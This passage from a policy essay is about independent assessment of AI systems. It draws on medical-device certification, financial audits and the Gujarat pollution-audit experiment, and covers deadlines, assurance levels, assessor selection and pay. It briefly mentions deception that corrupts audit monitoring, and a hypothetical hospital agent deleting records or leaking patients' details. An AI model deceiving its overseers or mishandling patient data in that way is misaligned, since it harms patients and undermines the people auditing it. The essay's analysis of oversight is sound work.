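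Manufacturers signed contracts much faster than they got certificates. In a separate survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, the share of manufacturers with a contract rose from 67% in 2023 to 90% in 2024. In October 2025, 38% of manufacturers had new certificates for at most 10% of the products they meant to keep selling, while 35% had them for more than 90%. Two years earlier, the figures were 57% and 22%. These trends are rough because the number of manufacturers who answered fell from 501 to 152.

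Some of the 38% had probably used the time well and were still waiting for a certificate. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system, so a manufacturer that signed in September 2024 might still not have had a certificate by October 2025. But many manufacturers also submitted incomplete files. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

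Most of the growth in certificates came from existing notified bodies. They issued about 3,600 in the year to October 2023 and 7,000 in the year to October 2025, while the number of notified bodies grew by only a quarter. These counts don't show whether the bodies hired more staff, became more efficient, received better files or reviewed them less closely.

Then capacity began to shrink. In 2025, Team-NB's members cut their own assessment staff by 8%, their first cut in over ten years, and their outside contractors by 21%. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges, so there may have been less to assess. The cuts still came at a bad time, because an 18-month assessment had to begin by mid-2026 to finish by December 2027.

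### Why waiting can pay

A regulator that keeps a deadline despite a shortage of assessors encourages superficial assessments. But postponing the deadline lets products stay on sale without the new assessment, and the companies that prepared least save the most money.

A company can also guess whether the regulator will postpone the deadline. Suppose that putting off the work saves €40,000 but would cost €100,000 in lost sales if the date holds. Waiting saves money on average if the chance of a postponement is above 60%. After one postponement, a company could easily think another is that likely. Such guesses are partly self-fulfilling, because the more manufacturers are late, the more products a regulator would have to take off the market, and no health ministry wants hospitals to lose thousands of devices in the same month.

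Postponement probably does more harm with AI than with medical devices. The old devices had at least passed an assessment under earlier laws, while many AI systems have never had an outside assessment.

The AI Act also exempts systems of a type already on sale before the date, unless their design changes significantly. This saves assessors a lot of work, but it gives developers a reason to launch just before the date and then avoid improvements that would trigger an assessment.

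### The same work over four dates

In the earlier example, assessors with 3,000 hours a week could fully assess only 60 of 120 companies, because all 120 came forward 8 weeks before the deadline. Postponing the deadline by a year doesn't help if the companies again wait until 8 weeks before the new one.

Now suppose the regulator splits the companies into four groups of 30, with deadlines three weeks apart, and each group requests its assessments 8 weeks before its own deadline. Each group needs 12,000 hours of work, which takes the assessors four weeks. They finish the groups in weeks 4, 8, 12 and 16, ahead of the deadlines in weeks 8, 11, 14 and 17.

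| Deadline | Full assessments finished on time |
|---|---|
| One date | 60 |
| One date, a year later | 60 |
| Four dates, three weeks apart | 120 |

The last group gets only nine extra weeks, and nobody has to work faster or start earlier.

Deadlines need to be further apart when specialists are scarce. In the earlier example, specialists in testing AI agents could handle only three jobs a week, so each group of 30 companies needs 10 weeks of their time. If the groups' deadlines are 13 weeks apart, the specialists can serve 24 companies in each group on time, or 96 in all, compared with 24 if every company has the same deadline. The other six in each group finish up to two weeks late, unless the regulator makes companies book 10 weeks ahead.

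One way to stagger deadlines is by risk. Under the MDR, higher-risk devices have the earlier date. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) says this is meant to manage the notified bodies' workload while protecting patients' access to devices. Staggering by risk puts assessors where they can prevent the most harm, but the riskiest products often need the same few specialists, and companies will argue that their products belong in a lower class.

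Staggering deadlines by company size is simpler than staggering them by risk, and large companies can better afford to go first while the method is new. The US started with larger companies when it introduced audits of internal controls under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In AI, though, size is a poor guide to danger, since a small company can release a model that helps people attack computer networks.

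A regulator could give each company its own date for a yearly audit. If Illinois assigned each large developer a month by lot, instead of starting all the audits on the same day, a few good teams could audit the developers one after another each year. Readers would be comparing reports from different months, though, and models can change a lot between January and October. A developer that knew its month could also delay a risky launch until just after the audit.

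### Contracts, provisional reports and minimum windows

A regulator can temporarily accept a signed contract with an assessor in place of a finished assessment, as the EU did under its Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Contracts are easy to check, and they show how much work is coming. But assessors can sign up for more work than they can handle, and a client that already meets the legal requirement may stop answering their questions. A contract should therefore count only until a fixed date, and only if the client has handed over complete files by then.

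A provisional report gives readers some findings sooner. The assessor publishes the results it has by the deadline, lists what it has not tested, and commits to a second report, perhaps 90 days later. The second report may never come, because the client already has a result to publicise and the assessor has moved on to other work. To prevent this, the first report could expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that certificates for all AI audits should lapse after a set time or when the system changes materially.

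Release deadlines need a different remedy, since the developer sets them. Under a minimum testing window, a developer can't launch until, say, 20 working days after the assessor gets working access. If access comes ten days late, the launch moves back ten days, whereas now the assessor loses that time.

Under this rule, an assessor with three clients could have 20 days for each and still spend only a week on each, so the rule would also have to set minimum hours. If every change to the model restarted the testing period, developers would avoid fixing faults that testers found. A shorter period for retesting small fixes would reduce that problem.

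In December 2025, the European Commission instead proposed maximum times for notified bodies' reviews of medical devices. IPN's *EU draft rules on Annex VII* reports that Team-NB is concerned about unintended effects on quality, capacity and cost. Manufacturers need protection from endless reviews, but a maximum gives the assessor a deadline on every job, even when there is no rush. The draft would pause the time limit at defined points, which would also be useful in AI testing, for example while an assessor's access is down.

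### Asking for less

The EU also reduced the number of AI systems that need an assessor. Its new law narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient generally no longer counts as high-risk. It also confirms that manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can still follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body where the product law allows it. When standards are late, more manufacturers therefore need a notified body and, according to Team-NB, each assessment becomes more complex.

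An assessor can also narrow a single job. Suppose a client has four areas of risk that each need 100 hours, but the assessor has only 200. It can cover two areas fully or all four at half depth. If each area has one serious problem, and full depth finds 80% of such problems while half depth finds 50%, then covering two areas finds 1.6 problems on average and covering all four finds 2.0. Narrowing the job can therefore find fewer problems, but it lets readers know which areas nobody has checked, whereas a half-depth report on all four looks like a thorough one.

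That advantage depends on who chooses the areas. A client would prefer the two where it expects to do well, so the assessor should start with the most dangerous areas. US regulators narrowed financial control audits in a similar way in 2007.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which are labels for how much a reader can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. The costs are their own rough estimates.

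| Level | Time | Can find | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Sloppy practice; favourable test results picked from many | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
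| 3, high | Several years, continuous | Most concealment; large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor tests one system, mainly as an outside user would, and largely relies on what the company says about the rest. At level 2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, reads records of decisions and interviews staff from several departments. At level 3, the auditor may examine anything in the company and watches major training runs as they happen. At level 4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat, so several independent teams make surprise inspections and check the computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues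 compare level 4 to verifying an arms treaty.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately, and that levels 3 and 4 could be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

The levels would help in a rush because a company with five weeks left could buy a sound level 1 audit instead of a hurried level 2 audit. They would also show when an assessment has enough time for a level but too little access. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, for example, are long enough for level 2, but its access to staff and records seems much too narrow.

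The cheapest level could become the norm. A company could meet the White House accord with level 1, for example, and have little reason to pay for more. A law could avoid this by requiring a specific level and raising it on a published timetable, which would also help audit firms plan what skills to hire for.

### Declining to give a conclusion

An assessor that runs out of time can also decline to draw a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Financial auditors have formal rules for this. If they can't get enough evidence and the missing evidence could matter a great deal, they state publicly that they are giving no opinion.

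An assessor who declines because the developer delivered the model late should tell readers so. If the developer refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst. Otherwise a company with something to hide could do better by withholding records than by sharing them.

Assessors can also use this option to avoid awkward questions, as most auditors of online platforms seem to have done with the obligations under investigation.

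Lawmakers also have to decide whether a report without a conclusion meets a deadline. If it does, some clients will be happy to get one. If it doesn't, the assessor will come under pressure to write a conclusion that the evidence can't support. One compromise is to accept such a report as proof that the company hired an assessor, but still require a finished assessment a few months later.

### How a buyer could misread a limited report

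Suppose an assessor had three weeks and ordinary customer access, and found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A hospital choosing an AI agent to manage appointments might see only "independently assessed" on the developer's website. The hospital needs to know whether the agent deletes records or reveals patients' details, which the assessor never looked at.

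A buyer who reads the whole report can still trust it too much, because an assessor can truthfully report finding nothing serious after either a full or a limited assessment. With the same invented figures as before, about 8% of clean reports from full assessments miss a serious problem. If a limited assessment finds only 40% of serious problems instead of 80%, that share rises to about 20%.

Level numbers could also mislead readers. They describe the strength of the evidence, so a model with a level 2 audit isn't necessarily safer than one with a level 1 audit. The level 2 auditor may have found more problems because it looked harder.

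Limited reports also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. The assessor could state the finding, the version tested, the main risks left out and an expiry date in one sentence, and require the client to quote that sentence in full.

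## Rules on who may assess, who pays and who checks the assessors

Moving a deadline or narrowing the work gives assessors more time for each job, but the client still picks and pays them. Other safeguards keep weak assessors out of the market, prevent the client from choosing the assessor, or provide for checks on the assessor's work.

### What registration did to small audit firms

For nearly 25 years before 2002, US audit firms mainly reviewed each other. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of that year required every firm that audits a listed company to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board's inspectors read a sample of each firm's working papers, which record what the auditors tested and found. They visit the largest firms every year and small ones about every three years.

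DeFond and Lennox reported in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or failed to follow PCAOB rules, and reviewers and inspectors had found more severe faults in their work. The auditors who replaced them were also more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, which a lenient auditor would be reluctant to do.

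Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, instead judged audits by abnormal accruals and later corrections in the clients' accounts. They did not find that the small firms that left had done worse audits than the small firms that replaced them. Both results can be right if the firms that left were bad at following rules but about average at auditing. The first result is also partly to be expected, since a firm that avoids voluntary reviews is likely to leave when reviews become compulsory. Registration backed by inspection clearly drives out firms that don't want to be inspected, but the evidence that those firms were worse auditors is mixed.

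### California's two laws and Virginia's study

California enacted two laws on AI assessors in September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert assessors. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and the methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free of the client's control. A client may pay a designated assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend an assessor, such as for misrepresentations in its reports or poor records.

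The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. No developer has to hire a designated assessor. The main incentive to hire one would be legal. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

Under an earlier version of the bill, a new commission would have written two standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped the commission and the duty to write those standards. A well-qualified designated assessor could therefore still have to decide what to check a system against, as the auditors of online platforms did.

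The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors can't seek a job with a client during its audit, or take on a client if they have ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct through the register, and the state can remove an auditor from it. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the disclosure and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them, though their licence doesn't show that they can test an AI agent.

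The Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due, so developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without a list of designated assessors. The ban on unregistered auditors starts a year later.

Virginia has only started a study. Its legislature told a joint commission on technology to recommend a law for licensing AI auditors, and legislators will probably be considering a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for the California bills, so its timetable may be optimistic.

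### Whether strict entry makes a shortage worse

In the earlier example, the existing assessors had time for 60 of 120 companies before the deadline. Suppose that a fifth of those assessors find only 10% of serious problems, while the others find 80%. As before, 30% of companies have a serious problem.

| | Anyone may assess | Weakest fifth excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assessed | 60 | 48 |
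| Serious problems found | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 13% | 8% |

Excluding the weakest assessors lengthens the queue by 12 companies but loses almost no findings. But if the excluded assessors were merely inexperienced and would have found 50% of problems, assessors would have found 13.3 problems without the rule, and excluding a fifth of the assessors would lose almost two of those.

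An entry rule therefore has to separate useless assessors from inexperienced ones, and years of experience are a poor guide in a field this new. A rule like the US defence department's for lead cybersecurity assessors would shut out both groups. An agency could instead give applicants a model with planted faults and count how many they find in a week. This would directly measure the first factor in assessment quality, but only for the kinds of fault the agency thought to plant. Applicants would also soon start sharing the answers.

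In a rush, the agency that registers assessors can itself become a bottleneck. European notified bodies waited more than two years on average for designation under the medical device rules. To avoid such delays, an agency could grant provisional registration to newcomers who work under an experienced assessor, and have that assessor sign the report. A register also lets a regulator count the available assessors before it sets a deadline.

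### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying assessors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

On paper, the scheme already had strict rules. Each four-person team needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

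In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years, and the other 240 kept hiring auditors as before.

The new system had four parts:

- Researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
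- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

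Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant readings that were false, as a share of all readings | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
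| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while independent readings showed that 59% did. Reporting a false figure just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) kept a plant out of trouble without making it look suspiciously clean. The new system greatly reduced this kind of cheating but didn't end it.

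Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system. The results therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. The firms knew how to measure pollution, but the old system gave them little reason to measure it or to report what they found.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution levels were lower than the other group's by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The size of the difference is less certain, because a few plants in the other group had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

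The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator seldom cut off a plant's power or warned that it would close the plant when readings were slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit. Honest reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on those reports.

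### Which part of the package worked

Nobody can tell from the experiment how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

Some evidence supports paying assessors for accuracy. When this pay began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the trend. That comparison wasn't randomised, though, so some other change at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

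Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would fail on their own. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can simply keep the extra money. Repeat readings help less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than their costs, they could not afford to take the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part would have no experimental evidence that it works alone.

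Gujarat did keep random assignment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that since March 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors across the state, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can choose who audits a plant. The four researchers who ran the Gujarat experiment belong to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments.

The experiment did not involve a deadline rush. More auditors applied than the new system needed, probably because it paid well. A second team could also repeat a pollution reading at the same pipe, whereas many findings about an AI developer are judgements about its staff and procedures. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

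### Choosing assessors for AI developers

An AI version might have developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire and assign assessors. This would stop developers from comparing several assessors and hiring the most lenient. It would also stop assessors from getting more work by pleasing developers.

If six developers need assessments and only five teams are capable of doing them, one developer has to wait, even if assessors are assigned by lot. Drawing lots is still fairer than letting the richest developer go first. A purely random draw could also send biology specialists to test a model's hacking skills, so the body in charge would have to draw separately within each specialism, where there might be only one or two candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business. That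 would suit frontier developers, but they and the public would be stuck with any weak assessor for longer.

The law would also have to require developers to give their assigned assessors access. Under a voluntary accord, a developer that disliked its assessor could delay access until the testing window had closed, and nobody could force it to cooperate. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could shut a plant that failed to submit an audit.

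The US Congress considered something similar for credit rating agencies, which also have a conflict of interest because the companies that issue securities choose and pay them. In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board overseen by the SEC pick the agency that would give the first rating to securities built from loans such as mortgages. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea and allowed it to prefer an alternative. The SEC reported in December 2012, and no assignment system followed.

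Duflo and colleagues note a smaller change in 2008, when New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee when it dislikes a rating, but the agency still has to worry about whether the issuer will return. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

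### Checking the assessor's work

An inspector can compare an assessor's working papers with its report. In AI testing, the papers would include test logs, the exact prompts, the model version, and notes on anything odd that the assessor decided to ignore. The comparison could expose copied results and tests that nobody ran. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share* says the studies as a whole suggest that PCAOB inspections improved financial audits. But inspectors usually arrive after a report is published, and during a rush they can check only a smaller share of reports.

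Repeating some of the tests can expose mistakes and made-up results sooner. Suppose an assessor reports 50 results and has made up three of them. A second team that repeats ten at random has about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. Unlike pollution readings, two honest sets of AI tests can differ a lot. A model that succeeds half the time could easily score 7 out of 10 in one set and 4 out of 10 in the next, so the second team needs enough runs to distinguish chance variation from a false report. It also needs the same checkpoint, the same tools and a developer willing to keep both available.

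Repeating an assessor's tests doesn't reveal what the assessor left out, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons. To spot such gaps, readers need a published scope. They also need to know the assessor's ties to the client. Under SB 813, designated assessors must file yearly reports on their methods and on changes in funding that bear on their independence. They can redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so that an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

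Liability makes assessors pay for harm they should have prevented, but it gives small firms too little reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a lenient assessor had a 4% chance of losing $3 million, an average cost of $120,000. If the firm owns only $500,000 and can go bankrupt, the average cost falls to $20,000 because the firm can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid, but it would make assessors more careful only if insurers checked their work and charged careless firms more.

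Established firms may instead respond to liability by promising less. The auditors who withheld conclusions about online platforms may also have feared legal trouble. Raising penalties during a deadline rush could therefore lead to fewer assessors and vaguer reports. One solution is to protect assessors from liability if they document reasonable tests and disclose the tests' limits, while punishing those that report tests they never did.

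### Proposals for national rules

Assessors have begun to propose standards for their own work. Desai wants minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent quality reviews. She also argues that firms should face scrutiny when they assess controls they helped to design, and that the requirements should stay affordable for small developers. These standards would suit existing assurance firms, which already follow similar rules in other fields. A research non-profit that is very good at testing models but has no quality-review department would find them harder to meet.

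Anthropic, an AI developer, also published a framework in June 2026 that would require developers of advanced AI to hire a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law taking effect. The evaluator couldn't have a financial interest in the developer. It would see the unredacted risk report and publish its own view, including on whether the redactions were appropriate. These protections are useful, but giving every covered developer the same six-month deadline would create a rush unless the law staggered the dates.

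Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that several other ideas were under discussion by mid-September. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking about an industry standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on FINRA, the industry body that regulates US stockbrokers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models.

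An industry body could pool the fees and assign the assessors, which would make it similar to the Gujarat system. But developers could also use it to set easy standards for themselves, so who appointed its board would matter a great deal. Musk's idea would help most with the shortage, since developers employ many of the people best able to test a model. But a competitor has reasons to exaggerate faults and learn secrets, and two companies that expect to test each other could agree to test leniently.

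None of these proposals set binding rules before the accord. At the end of September, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. The commitments were still voluntary in December.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Miranda Bogen, one of its writers, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as requiring companies to fix the faults the testers find. The Gujarat results support her point, since the plants that cleaned up were the ones facing serious penalties.

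### What could be ready for the accord's date

The accord's signatories had four weeks to hire an auditor, and the accord doesn't say how qualified or independent the auditor must be. Desai, a prominent critic of this omission, heads a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

The accord does not prevent a consultancy from auditing safety controls it helped design. This gap matters more because the companies are still working out their controls while they hire auditors, so the same consultancy could help design the controls in December and audit them in February.

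| Safeguard | Could start within | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the scope, conflicts and reasons for redactions | Weeks | The client has to agree |
| Fixing the fee and paying it in advance | Weeks | Some assessors take no fee |
| Barring an auditor from assessing controls it designed | Weeks | Fewer firms to choose from |
| Having a second team repeat some tests | A few months | Spare assessors and access to the same model |
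| Assigning assessors and paying them from a common fund | A year or more | A list of qualified assessors and a legal duty to admit them |
| Inspecting assessors' working papers | One to three years | Legal powers, trained inspectors and agreed standards |
| Registration and accreditation | Two years or more | Criteria for a new field |
| Liability | Several years | Courts have to decide what a careful assessor would have done |

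The times are rough estimates. The PCAOB began inspecting firms in 2003, a year after Congress created it, but the profession it inspected was already established. California has set itself deadlines of 2028 for its criteria and 2029 for its register.

The first three safeguards need only a few contract clauses, so companies could adopt them by 31 December. But they depend heavily on the honesty of both parties to the contract. Repeat tests depend less on that honesty, and a company could prepare for them in the same contract by agreeing to keep the tested model available for six months and to give a second team access to it. An outsider, such as a university or a government institute, should pick that team and choose which tests it repeats.

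The contract could also require the auditor to keep its full records for several years and show them to any inspector that a later law creates. No such inspector exists yet, but an auditor that expects one has a reason to do the work properly now.
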